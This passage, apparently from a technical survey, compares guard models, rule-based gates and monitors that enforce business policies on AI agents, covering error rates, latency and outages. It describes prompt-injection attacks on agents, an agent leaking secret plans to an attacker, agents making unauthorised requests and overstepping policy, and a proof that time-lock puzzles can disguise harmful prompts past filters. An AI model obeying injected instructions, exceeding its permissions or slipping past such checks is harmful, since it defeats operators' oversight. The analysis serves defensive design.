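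The stricter rule also removed the benefit of adding new attack strategies during training. When only "block" stopped calls, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time against a guard trained on the original 18 strategies and 8.2% of the time against one trained on the growing collection. When "verify" also stopped calls, the guard trained on the original strategies had a marginally lower rate. Most of the benefit from the added strategies had come from the guard blocking violations that it would otherwise have marked "verify".

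The guard's good results in new scenarios may not carry over to a different business, because those scenarios came from the same simulator and used the same ten kinds of rule. Shang and colleagues also tried 180 cases in which a language model simulated the tools' responses. In these, the trained guard missed 2% of violations but blocked 48% of harmless calls. On VIOLA, a benchmark of records from teams of agents, it missed 19% of the runs with violations and wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 harmless ones.

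The comparison also lacks a rule-based check. Shang and colleagues kept only test cases that their coded rule checker could decide, so such a check might have beaten every guard in the table. They intend the trained guard for written policies that nobody has turned into code, and note that an operator with complete coded checks can use them directly. PolicyGym therefore gives no reason to replace a coded check of the shop's $100 limit with a guard model.

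### Adding rules to an agent that knows the policy

Palumbo and colleagues tested policy-aware agents together with a gate that used rules instead of a guard model. The original version of their paper called the system PCAS (Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems) and reported that it raised compliance on customer-service tasks from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in the runs that used it. The compliance figure must have measured something besides forbidden actions, since it was below 100% even without violations. The current version of the paper renames the system FORGE and omits those percentages.

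The FORGE tests measured task success. Three models each attempted 164 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline and shop, four times with FORGE and four times without it. The agents had the written policy in both cases. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks, falling from 82.5% to 81.0%.

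A gate can help an agent succeed by explaining why it refused an action, so that the agent can correct its plan. For example, one airline rule blocks bookings that include checked bags the customer never requested. The agent can then remove the bags and try again. Palumbo and colleagues found that average success was 31 percentage points higher with the gate when they counted only the combinations of airline task and model in which FORGE had blocked something.

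FORGE prevented violations without reducing accuracy in a test of drug-safety research. Agents had to get a supervisor's approval before using a government database. In 15 runs without the gate, 40 unauthorised requests went through, compared with none in 15 runs with it. The gate refused 40 requests, after which the agents obtained approval and tried again. All 30 runs reached the correct answer.

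Protection against prompt injection had much greater drawbacks. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that places malicious instructions in material an agent reads during banking, travel and office tasks. They tested two FORGE policies and a simpler filter, in which a language model chooses the tools a task needs. All the agents also used a defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

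| Added protection | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Filter on permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, checking who requested each action and where its details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, forbidding consequential actions after the agent reads untrusted material | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Both FORGE policies cut the attack success rate below 1%, but the agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the looser one. The stricter policy resembles the fence that Dongol studied, so these figures suggest how much ordinary work such a fence can prevent. An operator who compared only the attack rates would choose the stricter policy, even though the agent failed two-thirds of its ordinary tasks under it.

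### Rules for hazards that someone has foreseen

Wang and colleagues designed AgentSpec as a simpler language for writing rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For a money transfer, the condition might be that the recipient is not a family member, and the response might be to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider. This format can express the shop's policy: when the agent proposes a refund, and the amount exceeds $100, ask a member of staff.

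In the robot simulation, the researchers wrote the rules themselves. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on which of the ten types of hazard they involved, but with them it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules also prevented every breach of traffic law.

For agents that write and run code, Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs. In the detailed results, however, the agent tried to run code 422 times across 750 risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The share is 91% without two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the intended flaw.

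The researchers, acting as the human reviewers, then checked the flagged code. They judged 58 of the 333 programs harmless and let them run. An automatic block would have stopped those 58 too, so the low number of mistakes depended partly on human review.

The researchers based their rules on the benchmark's descriptions of its hazards, and nobody tried to get around the rules. The results therefore show that rules work well against hazards the rule writer has foreseen. They are weaker evidence of how well rules work against a new kind of hazard or an attacker who studies the rules.

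### How far the tests can be compared

The results do not form a ranking, because the researchers compared their gates with different things and counted different costs.

| Test | What the gate was compared with | Who tried to cause a violation | Was harmless work measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport contest | The same gate with a looser policy | People who could adapt | No |
| PolicyGym | An agent policing itself | A model, with requests fixed before the test | Refusals only |
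| FORGE, customer service | The same agent without the gate | Nobody, beyond the demands of ordinary customers | Yes, as tasks completed |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | The same agent with a simpler defence | The benchmark, with fixed instructions | Yes, as tasks completed |
| AgentSpec, robot | The same agent without rules | The benchmark, with fixed instructions | Yes, as tasks completed |

The contest's 0% and the trained guard's 8.2%, for example, do not show that a rule-based check is better than a guard model. The contest policy may have refused every transfer, while the guard had to separate compliant actions from violations that used the same tools. Counting refusals also doesn't show whether the agent completed its task. An agent may still not finish after a guard lets a harmless action through, and an agent that polices itself may find a compliant way to do what the customer wants instead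 of stopping.

Comparisons within each study are more reliable. FORGE's customer-service results support adding well-written rules to an agent that already knows the policy, although those rules covered a known set of tasks. PolicyGym supports choosing a guard model by its measured errors. None of the four studies compared giving the agent the policy, using a rule-based check, using a guard model, and combining them, all on the same tasks. An operator deciding between them would need that comparison, with the same attackers and a count of the legitimate work each arrangement completes.

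## What an external gate cannot judge

A gate can decide only from its rules and records. That is enough to hold a $250 refund, because the rule only compares the amount with a limit. Other violations are harder to find in a single request, because some consist of several permitted actions in a row and others depend on a fact missing from the gate's records. A few cannot be caught by any mechanism that works by watching what a program does.

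### Rules about a sequence of actions

Suppose the shop also has an agent that writes to its business clients and is allowed to read client files and email outside addresses. If it reads one client's file and then emails another client, it may disclose confidential prices. A gate that checks each request separately allows both steps, and banning either would stop the agent from doing its job.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of everything the agent has done so far:

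*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*, *Σ*) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P* is its path so far, and *s* is the action it proposes next. *Σ* is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that carrying out *s* would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce any decision. An ordinary permission list is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. A prompt doesn't fit the definition, because it doesn't evaluate the proposed action.

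One of their example policies would cover the client file. The operator gives each data source a sensitivity level, and the gate records the highest level the agent has read. An outgoing message's score is that level divided by the top of the scale, and any other action scores 0. On a scale from 0 to 5, if the agent has read only the public price list (level 0), its email scores 0. Once it has read a client file at level 4, the same email scores 0.8. If the shop requires a person to review anything above 0.5, the gate holds the email for review.

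The gate can do this by keeping a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level, the number of steps and whether a person has approved anything, instead of rereading the whole history. Similarly, a daily cap on refunds needs only a single running total. Some policies also need the shared record. For example, if one of a bank's agents has read about a pending deal and then gives a task to an agent on the trading side, neither agent's own path shows that the bank has breached the barrier between its departments.

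The policy is crude because it scores what the agent has read and ignores what the email contains. Combining policies may also make the gate stop an action that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action violates at least one policy as 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…, which assumes that the violations are independent. With this formula, twenty policies that each give a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64. Their paper reports no experiments. Nobody has yet checked the scores against real violations, so they are hard to interpret as probabilities. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a gate of this kind, and its software treats the scores as severity ratings for that reason.

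*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), first published in March, describes working software that keeps state across requests. The software gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the kind of action, the resource involved and the agent's recent behaviour. By default, the gate approves scores up to 39, sends scores from 40 to 69 to a person and denies anything higher. In one test, an agent made the same financial request 500 times, and each request on its own scored 35.

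| Requests | Score | What changed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 35 | Nothing yet | Approved |
| 3–10 | 50 | Three identical requests within five minutes | Sent to a person |
| 11–13 | 70 or more | More than ten requests within a minute | Denied |
| 14–500 | None | Three denials started a cooldown | Blocked |

The same scoring system without memory approved all 500 requests. This difference follows from the test's design, since each request scored below the limit and the system without memory could not count them. The requests were also harmless. The result shows that the gate counts reliably, but not that it can distinguish fraud from a surge of legitimate requests. If a faulty batch of coffee machines led to hundreds of genuine claims, a gate with these settings could block them too.

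The designer also has to decide which past actions are relevant. An earlier version of the protocol counted all of an agent's requests together. After eleven harmless reads of public data, it denied an unrelated transfer that should have gone to a person. Fernandez fixed this by counting requests separately for each combination of agent, action and resource, but the narrower count can miss an unusual number of requests spread over many resources. The gate logs every read it approves, but neither version has a scoring rule that links an earlier read to a later outgoing message, so neither would connect the client file with the email.

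### Facts missing from the request

Fernandez also connected the gate to a small language model, DeepSeek-R1:8B. The gate stopped two transfers that the model requested because of prompt injection. It also refused a legitimate transfer of $50 to a savings account, because it scored only the type of action and the category of account, not the amount or the purpose. Fernandez notes that a real deployment would put a personal savings account in a less restricted category, so the gate would refer the transfer to a person instead of refusing it. The quality of the gate's decision would then depend on how well someone had labeled the account.

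*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies what happens when the deciding fact is missing altogether. In one example, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, the Team Reference Sheet, contains pay guidance that only managers and human resources staff may see. Someone in human resources had put it there temporarily. The user means no harm, and nothing in the request or the list of files reveals the restriction.

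The researchers, at the software company Atlassian, wrote 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 harmless ones. The risky cases included messages to people who had left and summaries that mixed public with confidential material. Five models attempted every case after being told to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions. People then reviewed every run.

The agents violated the policy in 286 of 300 risky runs. When the prompt included the organisation's general rules, the number fell to 122, with individual models ranging from 15 of 60 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 of 60 for GPT-5.4 nano. The prompt still didn't specify which files or contacts the rules applied to.

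Wu and Gong also tested two external checks on the runs without the policy. A content filter searched for visible signs such as sums of money and the word "salary". The other check, Sentinel, had access to a model of the organisation's data, with labels for its people, documents and projects.

| Check | Violations blocked | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 122 of 304 | 5 of 296 | 68.8% |
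| Sentinel | 267 of 304 | 5 of 295 | 93.0% |

The violations include 18 from cases meant to be harmless. The filter was deliberately simple, so its result does not measure the performance of commercial products. But even a much better filter would have trouble with a normal-looking message involving a contact whose contract had expired.

Sentinel tries out each outgoing action on a temporary copy of its data. If the agent has read an internal quarterly report and then tries to email an outside partner, Sentinel adds a link from the report to the partner in the copy. It then checks seven rules and blocks the email because internal information would reach an outsider. When a fact needed for a rule is missing, Sentinel sends a question to a person. Ten of the 37 violations it missed led to such a question, so a well-informed person could have stopped them.

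These results depend on unusually good data. Wu and Gong gave Sentinel every relevant fact and wrote its rules for the eight kinds of violation they tested. In a separate experiment, Sentinel caught every violation when the data was complete, but an average of 87% when a random tenth of the entries was missing and 52% when half were missing. Removing the labels that marked people and documents as internal or external reduced its detection rate to 40%. Few companies are likely to have labels as complete as the benchmark's.

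Wu and Gong conclude that enforcement should be separate from the model's reasoning. Their experiment shows only that whatever makes the decision, whether that is the agent or an external gate, needs the organisation's records. The agents never had access to the labels, and an agent that could look up who was allowed to read the Team Reference Sheet might have left it out. Some facts, however, aren't in any record. If a customer falsely claims that a coffee machine arrived broken, neither the agent nor the gate can look up the truth.

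### What watching a program can enforce

Better records let a gate judge more, but they cannot remove every limit. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to violate a policy. He proved that they can enforce only "safety properties", rules under which some bad thing never happens. Each run of the program must be judged on its own, and any violation must occur at a definite point, after which nothing the program does can undo it.

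The rule against paying more than $100 without confirmation has both features, as does Schneider's example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Basin (2012) notes that access rules based on a program's history also belong to this class. The client-file policy is therefore enforceable in principle, once the operator sets a threshold at which the gate must act.

Suppose the shop also requires that refund decisions never depend on a customer's nationality. The agent rejects one customer's claim, and the gate has a complete record of the agent's actions. The record doesn't show whether nationality made a difference, because that depends on what the agent would have done if only the nationality had been different. Checking the rule requires comparing possible runs, and a monitor has only the actual one. Schneider shows that all rules about information flow, which restrict what someone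 can infer about one thing by observing another, have this problem.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. The shop could remove nationality from the records the agent reads, although a name or an address might still hint at it. The ban on sending messages after reading a file prevents the agent from leaking the file in a message, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Schneider points out that a stricter rule may forbid harmless runs too. The stricter FORGE policy had this drawback in the AgentDojo tests.

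The rule "every valid claim is eventually paid" is unenforceable for a different reason. However long the customer has waited, the agent could still pay tomorrow, so the gate can never establish that the rule has been broken. A five-day deadline would make a violation detectable, but a gate that can only refuse actions still cannot make the payment.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor able to suppress a program's actions and insert its own can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Such a gate might hold back one half of an exchange until the other half was ready, then release both. But Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor still has access only to individual runs, so it cannot enforce the nationality rule.

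### Why text is harder to check than an amount

A more recent result concerns filters meant to recognise harmful text. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a powerful, untrusted model and a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. The filter's designers can try prompts on the model but can't inspect its internals, and the filter must run much faster than the model. It must also let ordinary prompts through, so it can't simply block everything.

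The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are encrypted messages that are easy to create but take a large, fixed amount of computation to open. Opening the best-known kind means squaring a number a set number of times, one after another, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator can avoid this work with a secret shortcut. Ball and colleagues show that a harmful request locked in such a puzzle can be disguised as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle, but no filter without that time can reliably tell the disguised prompt from an ordinary one.

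Filters on a model's answers face a similar limit. Ball and colleagues construct cases in which a filter can't distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs longer than the model. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement.

The theorems show only that filtering fails for some models, which is less than that conclusion suggests. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived, but they argue that weaknesses which once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it does not show how often an ordinary filter fails. PolicyGym's measured error rates are more useful for estimating that.

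The result also gives little support to self-governance. In the proof, the model is the component that can't be trusted, so letting it approve its own actions would remove the only other check. The theorem about prompts would not apply to a guard as powerful as the agent, but that guard would need about as much compute to run, and someone would have to establish that it was trustworthy.

The $100 limit is largely unaffected. Ball and colleagues concede that a filter on answers is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. However well a customer disguises an instruction, the refund has to reach the payment system as an amount, an order and a card, and the gate can compare the amount with $100 without understanding the conversation. The agent's email to the customer is harder to check. Free text can convey the same information in countless ways, so a gate can check the recipient far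 more reliably than the meaning of the message.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The remaining argument for the agent's own judgement is that an agent can apply a rule's purpose to cases the rule's author never considered. Bandara and colleagues made this argument but didn't properly test it. Wu and Gong's results are better evidence. Agents that had the general rules avoided a violation in 178 of 300 risky runs, or 59%, without knowing which files and contacts were restricted. The content filter, which also lacked those facts, blocked 40% of violations in the other set of runs. The agents may have picked up on hints in a request's wording that no list of keywords would include. They may also have declined many harmless requests, which Wu and Gong didn't count.

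Defenders of external gates can answer that a gate can work without interpreting a rule's purpose if it refuses any action the policy doesn't cover and refers it to a person. Under this principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, the shop's gate would hold a gift card because its policy doesn't mention gift cards. The agent might also hold the card after reasoning about the purpose of the refund limit, but the gate would hold it every time, even if a customer had persuaded the agent to issue it.

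An external gate can catch a new kind of action because its rules don't cover it. This doesn't work when an ordinary permitted action, such as sharing a file with a colleague or issuing a $90 refund, is taken in new circumstances. If three customers request $90 refunds with the same photograph of the same broken machine, a gate that checks only amounts would allow all three. An agent that considers why the shop gives refunds could hold them.

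Sometimes a rule forbids what its purpose would allow, as with the $50 transfer to savings. An agent might correctly see that an exception is harmless. But dishonest customers also argue for exceptions, and in the simulated shop their arguments often succeeded. It is therefore safer to let the agent use its understanding of a rule's purpose as an extra reason to stop than to let it overrule the gate.

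Referring undefined cases to people also takes up their time. Suppose the shop has thirty agents that each propose 1,000 actions a day, and the policy leaves 3% of those actions undefined. Staff would receive 900 questions a day, which would take 30 hours to answer at two minutes each. Wu and Gong warn that people asked to confirm too many actions start approving them without thought. Kaptein and colleagues add that a reviewer sees one proposed action, but the steps leading up to it may already contain a violation.

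Even a careful reviewer needs the right information. The user who asked the agent to share the onboarding folder would probably have confirmed the request, because he didn't know about the pay guidance either. The gate has to send the question to someone who knows about the restriction, or include the restriction in the question. If the same question keeps coming up, the shop can turn the answer into a rule, leaving people fewer and more unusual cases to decide.

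## The delay an external gate adds, and what happens when it fails

A refund that needs a person's approval may wait for hours, but most of an agent's actions don't need that approval. For those, the delay depends on how long the gate takes to decide and record its decision.

### Where the time goes

Oswal and Cadeddu divide the delay into a network round trip to the gate, the policy evaluation, and a durable write, which saves a record of the decision that will survive a crash. All three happen after the agent chooses an action and before it carries the action out.

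Uchibeke reports that the median decision with the Open Agent Passport took 53 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Looking up the passport took about 20 of these, evaluating the policy 15, signing the decision 10 and handling the web request 8. These figures are a supplier's claims about its own product. They exclude the network trip between the agent and the gate, and the log write, which takes another 9 milliseconds but happens after the gate has answered.

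An operator can avoid the network trip by running the gate next to the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that such a gate decided in less than ten microseconds (millionths of a second). But Uchibeke's local version took 174 milliseconds, more than three times as long as the remote one, because of the overhead of running a separate Python process.

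When the decision is fast, saving the audit record to durable storage can account for most of the delay. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured median times in a working product of 1.27 milliseconds for the permission check, 3.68 for the content check and 6.34 for writing the audit record to a database. A test version that kept its records in memory took only about 0.05 milliseconds for the same step, but a crash would erase those records.

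### Why signing records in sequence creates a queue

A gate can make tampering detectable by signing each record and including in it a hash of the previous one. The gate then has to finish one record before it can complete the next, so requests that arrive together form a queue.

Suppose the gate writes records one at a time and each takes 10 milliseconds. A request that arrives alone waits 10 milliseconds, but if all thirty of the shop's agents send a request at once, the last one waits 300. On a quiet day most requests arrive alone, so the median stays low while the slowest responses take many times longer. The gate also can't handle more than 100 requests a second, however many processors it has. *Right to History* (2026) measured about 390 to 450 actions a second in a system that commits records one at a time. That is plenty for one person's agent, but too slow for a thousand agents that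 each act every two seconds.

Oswal and Cadeddu suggest that the gate answer the agent once the record is safely in a queue, and sign the record shortly afterwards. They call this a security decision, because until the gate signs the record, someone with access to the queue could alter it without leaving evidence.

Other designs seal records in groups. *Mandato* (2026) links every record to the previous one but seals and timestamps only periodic checkpoints. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a Merkle tree to combine the hashes of many records into a single hash, which it publishes on a blockchain. Checking that one record belongs to a batch of 10,000 takes only 14 hashes. The most recent records have weaker protection until the next checkpoint.

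### Measured delays

Published timings are also available for several other systems. *AgentWall* (2026) checks an agent's commands on the user's own computer. *Sapien* (2026) uses a language model to write a policy for each task, which code then enforces. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies rule-based checks first and uses a language model for the cases they can't resolve. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reviews customer-service actions with large general-purpose models, unlike the small PolicyGuard-4B model in the earlier guard comparison.

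| Source | What takes the time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentWall* | Rule-based check on the same computer | 0.2 milliseconds per action |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Rule-based check with 32 agents at once | 0.7 milliseconds per action |
| *Sapien* | Intercepting and logging the action | 15–45 milliseconds per action |
| Uchibeke (supplier's claim) | Remote rule-based check, without the network trip | 53 milliseconds per action |
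| Bandara and colleagues | The agent's self-check | 0.65 seconds per action |
| *Agent-Sentry* | A language model's verdict | 1.2 seconds per verdict |
| *PolicyGuard* | Guard-model reviews and the corrections they cause | 13–45 seconds per task |
| *Sapien* | A language model writing the policy | 43–100 seconds per task |

The researchers used different computers and tasks, so small differences mean little. But the gap between rule-based checks and those that call a language model is far too large to be due to the computers or tasks.

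Responding to refusals can add more delay than the check itself. In Palumbo and colleagues' drug-safety test, FORGE raised the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because agents had to obtain approval and try again. In customer service, where refusals were rarer, the average rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds on airline tasks and barely changed on shop tasks.

*SARC* (2026) calls any check that needs another language model call "structurally suspect", because it doubles the delay and can give different answers on different runs. An operator can keep such a check and avoid most of the delay by using it for only a small share of decisions. *Agent-Sentry* sent only 3.1% of decisions to its language model, which cut the average added time per task from 2.4 seconds to 0.073 seconds.

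*VIGIL* (2026), which checks agents against written instructions, added 4.38 seconds per run. A single language model call that translated the instructions into formal rules took 92.5% of that time, and an operator could store those rules and reuse them in later runs.

### A task of forty actions

Suppose an agent needs 40 actions to resolve a complicated complaint. A rule-based gate that takes 53 milliseconds per action adds about 2 seconds in total, or about 4 seconds if each request also needs a 50-millisecond network trip. A self-check that takes 0.65 seconds per action adds 26 seconds, and a guard model that takes 1.2 seconds adds 48 seconds. If a person has to approve just one of the actions and takes five minutes, that adds 300 seconds.

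The agent is slow by comparison. *ActPlane* (2026), a design that enforces rules through the operating system, puts one turn of a language model at 2 to 10 seconds. Forty turns therefore take 80 to 400 seconds, and the rule-based gate lengthens the task by less than 3%.

This calculation combines figures from unrelated systems, one of them a supplier's, but the gate would have to be about twelve times slower to take as long as the self-check. An agent that relies on its training alone is faster than either because it makes no separate check. Delay is therefore a reasonable objection to guard models, human approval and external checks on very fast systems, but a weak objection to external checks in general.

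An operator might try to hide the delay by starting an action while the check is still running. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls the outcome "post-action" denial, in which the action runs and the gate can only withhold its result. Withholding the result can keep a confidential record from the agent, but it can't reverse a $250 payment.

### Control loops that are too fast for a gate

Robots can tolerate much less delay. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) timed an external gate for a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. The checks before each action took less than a microsecond on average. On a real robot, they expect each message to the gate to add 100 to 500 microseconds.

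A program that controls a robot arm typically repeats its cycle of measuring and correcting every 1 to 10 milliseconds, and one that steers a moving robot does so every 10 to 100 milliseconds. Qin and colleagues conclude that the gate would not be a bottleneck in practice. This is convincing for steering, but a 500-microsecond message would take up half a 1-millisecond cycle, and a gate that took 53 milliseconds would miss dozens of those cycles.

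Qin and colleagues accept that an external gate may be too slow for motor control with cycles shorter than a millisecond and for collision-avoidance reflexes. They leave safety in those cases to the controller or to hardware that physically prevents dangerous movements. The gate can still check the higher-level decision. In one of their examples, it lets a robot pick up an object near people but lowers the limits on force and speed, which the controller can then apply in every cycle.

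### A thousand refund agents without a gate

Kaptein and colleagues call the gate a single point of failure. When it is unavailable, the operator must either block every agent (fail-closed) or let them all act unchecked (fail-open).

A gate that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 0.1% of the year's 8,760 hours, or 8.76 hours. If a large retailer has a thousand refund agents, each handling ten requests an hour, about 87,600 requests would arrive during that time. If 5% of them are for more than $100 and need a person's confirmation, that would be 4,380 requests.

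If the gate fails closed, all 87,600 refunds wait, including more than 83,000 that the agents could normally have paid at once. If the gate also checks emails and order lookups, the agents can't explain the delay to customers. No refund goes out without a check, but staff face a large backlog. If the outages were spread evenly over the year, they would last about a minute and a half a day, and few customers would notice. A single nine-hour outage just before a holiday would be much worse.

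If the gate fails open, the small refunds go out as usual and the 4,380 large ones depend on the agents' own judgement. Suppose the agents still have the limit in their prompts and correctly hold nine in ten. The other 438 go out without confirmation, and at $250 each they cost $109,500. Staff would have approved some of these, so the loss would be smaller. But the calculation assumes that requests stay the same during an outage, and a dishonest customer who learns that the gate is down has an incentive to ask for more.

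An attacker can exploit a gate whether it fails closed or fails open. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a fail-closed design, acknowledges that anyone able to keep its network connection cut could halt every agent in the affected area, and proposes backup connections to reduce this risk. The same attack on a fail-open gate would let agents act unchecked, which is usually worse when they handle money.

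Kaptein and colleagues consider fail-closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the gate's guarantees. Oswal and Cadeddu also prefer it, because a gate that fails open protects the operator only while nothing is wrong. They accept that the gate must be as reliable as the most critical system it controls. Qin and colleagues use fail-closed as their default for robots but warn that it may itself cause failures when timing is critical.

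An operator whose gate fails open needs an accurate record of what happened. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proposes marking actions that the gate never judged as "unevaluated". Counting them as compliant would overstate the agents' reliability, and counting them as violations would understate it. Staff could also use the label to find the 438 unconfirmed refunds afterwards.

### What a second gate gains

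The retailer could add a second gate that takes over when the first one fails. If the two fail independently and the switchover always works, both are down at the same time for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds.

Gates rarely fail entirely independently. If each is unavailable for a share *u* of the time, and a share *c* of that downtime has a cause that stops both, they are down together for

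*c* × *u* + ((1 − *c*) × *u*)².

With *u* at 0.001 and *c* at 0.1, both gates are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. Nearly all of that time comes from the shared cause, even though it accounts for only a tenth of each gate's downtime.

| Arrangement, with each part available 99.9% of the time | Time without a working gate each year |
|---|---|
| One gate | 8.8 hours |
| One gate that needs two other services to decide | 26 hours |
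| Two gates that fail independently | 32 seconds |
| Two gates that share a tenth of their downtime | 53 minutes |
| Two gates that share all their downtime | 8.8 hours |

A gate may depend on other services, such as one that lists cancelled permissions. The gate in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) refuses a request when it can't reach that service, when evidence about the current state of the system is incomplete, or when the permission rests on an outdated policy. This prevents an attacker from cutting the gate off from the service to use an old, compromised permission, but it also means that the failure of any one of these services can stop every agent.

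Shared configuration is an especially serious common cause of failure. Two gates in separate cities may still load the same policy file, and if that file is faulty, both fail at the same time.

### Two outages in security infrastructure

This has happened to ordinary security products. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, reported that the network began to fail at 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, without any attack (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to a database's permissions had caused the database to write duplicate entries into a file used by Bot Management, the company's system for detecting automated traffic. The file doubled in size and went out to all the machines in the network, where it exceeded the software's size limit and caused the software to fail (Cloudflare, quoted in Willison, 2025).

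Extra machines did not help, because they all received the same file. Uchibeke's gate also runs on Cloudflare. It runs in several regions, but that would not protect it from a fault that reached all of them.

According to Stas in Ops's (2025) summary of Cloudflare's report, the main recovery came at 14:30 and full recovery at 17:06, nearly six hours after the outage began. That is about two-thirds of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year. According to the same summary, the file that made Cloudflare's newer software return errors also made its older software give every request a bot score of 0 while it kept running. A faulty gate could likewise keep giving verdicts unrelated to the action, so an operator needs to check that its answers are correct, as well as that it responds.

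CrowdStrike, a security company, had a similar failure in software that runs on its customers' own computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that it released a routine configuration update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, to collect information about possible new threats. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update crashed more than eight million devices before CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft figures in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

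Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update did not repair the machines that had already crashed. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. A gate that runs beside each agent avoids the network trip and doesn't depend on a central service for every decision, but a bad update can still disable every copy, and someone may have to repair them one by one.

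The two outages show that distributing data can be as dangerous as distributing new software. Both companies had distributed a configuration file, and a policy update for a thousand agents is also a configuration file. Neither product is a gate for AI agents, so the outages don't show how often such gates will fail. Redmondmag's *CrowdStrike Blames Internal Testing Faults for Mass Outage* (2024) lists CrowdStrike's promised changes, including sending updates to a small group of machines first and giving customers more control over when they receive them. The retailer could likewise release each policy change to ten agents before the other 990, but an urgent change, such as closing a loophole that customers were already using, would then take longer to reach most agents.

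### Keeping some agents working

The retailer can keep a copy of the policy beside each agent, so decisions continue when the central gate is unreachable. The main drawback is that the copy may be out of date. If the retailer lowers the refund limit at noon, an agent that lost its connection at 11:55 keeps using the old limit. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which is about agents that manage data centres, accepts this slower response to change. Its agents fall back on their last valid local policy and keep to the last arrangement that worked for all of them.

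A local copy also can't track what other agents are doing. If the retailer has $10,000 left in a shared refund budget and two groups of agents lose contact with each other, each group could spend the full amount. The retailer can divide the budget in advance, but one group may then run out while the other has money to spare.

Reusing earlier decisions is a more limited option. *Faramesh* (2026) lets a gate do this only when the action, the policy and the relevant state are all the same. This might help an agent that looks up the same order repeatedly, but it won't help with a refund to a new customer.

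Short-lived permission tokens let agents continue through brief outages. The gate signs a token that permits certain actions for, say, ten minutes, and the payment service can verify it without contacting the gate. But a compromised agent keeps its permission until the token expires. At one $90 refund a minute, it could pay out $900 in ten minutes unless the token also limits the total. Tokens that expire sooner reduce the possible loss, but they cover shorter outages and the gate has to issue them more often. Oswal and Cadeddu use credentials that expire within minutes, but their gate also checks a kill switch on every request. The switch can stop an agent at its next action, but the agent needs the gate for every action.

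For longer outages, the retailer can define a reduced set of safe actions. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* describes a system that simulates the effects of changes before allowing them. When the simulation is unavailable, agents may take only actions that don't increase power use, move computing work or change how the network directs traffic. A refund agent might continue to look up orders, tell customers about the delay and add refunds to a queue, but make no payments, so customers would still wait for their money. Someone has to choose the allowed actions in advance, and the component that enforces them has to keep working when the main gate is down.

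### The model as a shared point of failure

Without the gate, all the agents could still fail together. If a thousand agents run on the same model, a message that persuades one of them is likely to persuade many others. Palumbo and colleagues saw the same failure repeat in a small test, where an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini sent secret plans to an attacker in all five trials, despite a prompt telling it not to leak data. With FORGE, the same agent leaked nothing in five trials under each of three policy settings.

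The retailer could run its agents on several different models, but it would have to test each one, and similar training may have left them with similar weaknesses. A flaw in a model can also be harder to notice than a broken gate. When a gate fails closed, refunds stop and customers complain within minutes. Agents with a shared weakness keep working normally, and the retailer may discover the problem only when its accounts show how much they have paid out.

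## Who can be trusted to run the gate

Once the shop moves its refund limit into a gate, it has to trust the gate and the people who supply and maintain it, instead of trusting the agent to keep to the limit.

### Five things a gate must be trusted with

| What the shop trusts the gate to do | How this can fail |
|---|---|
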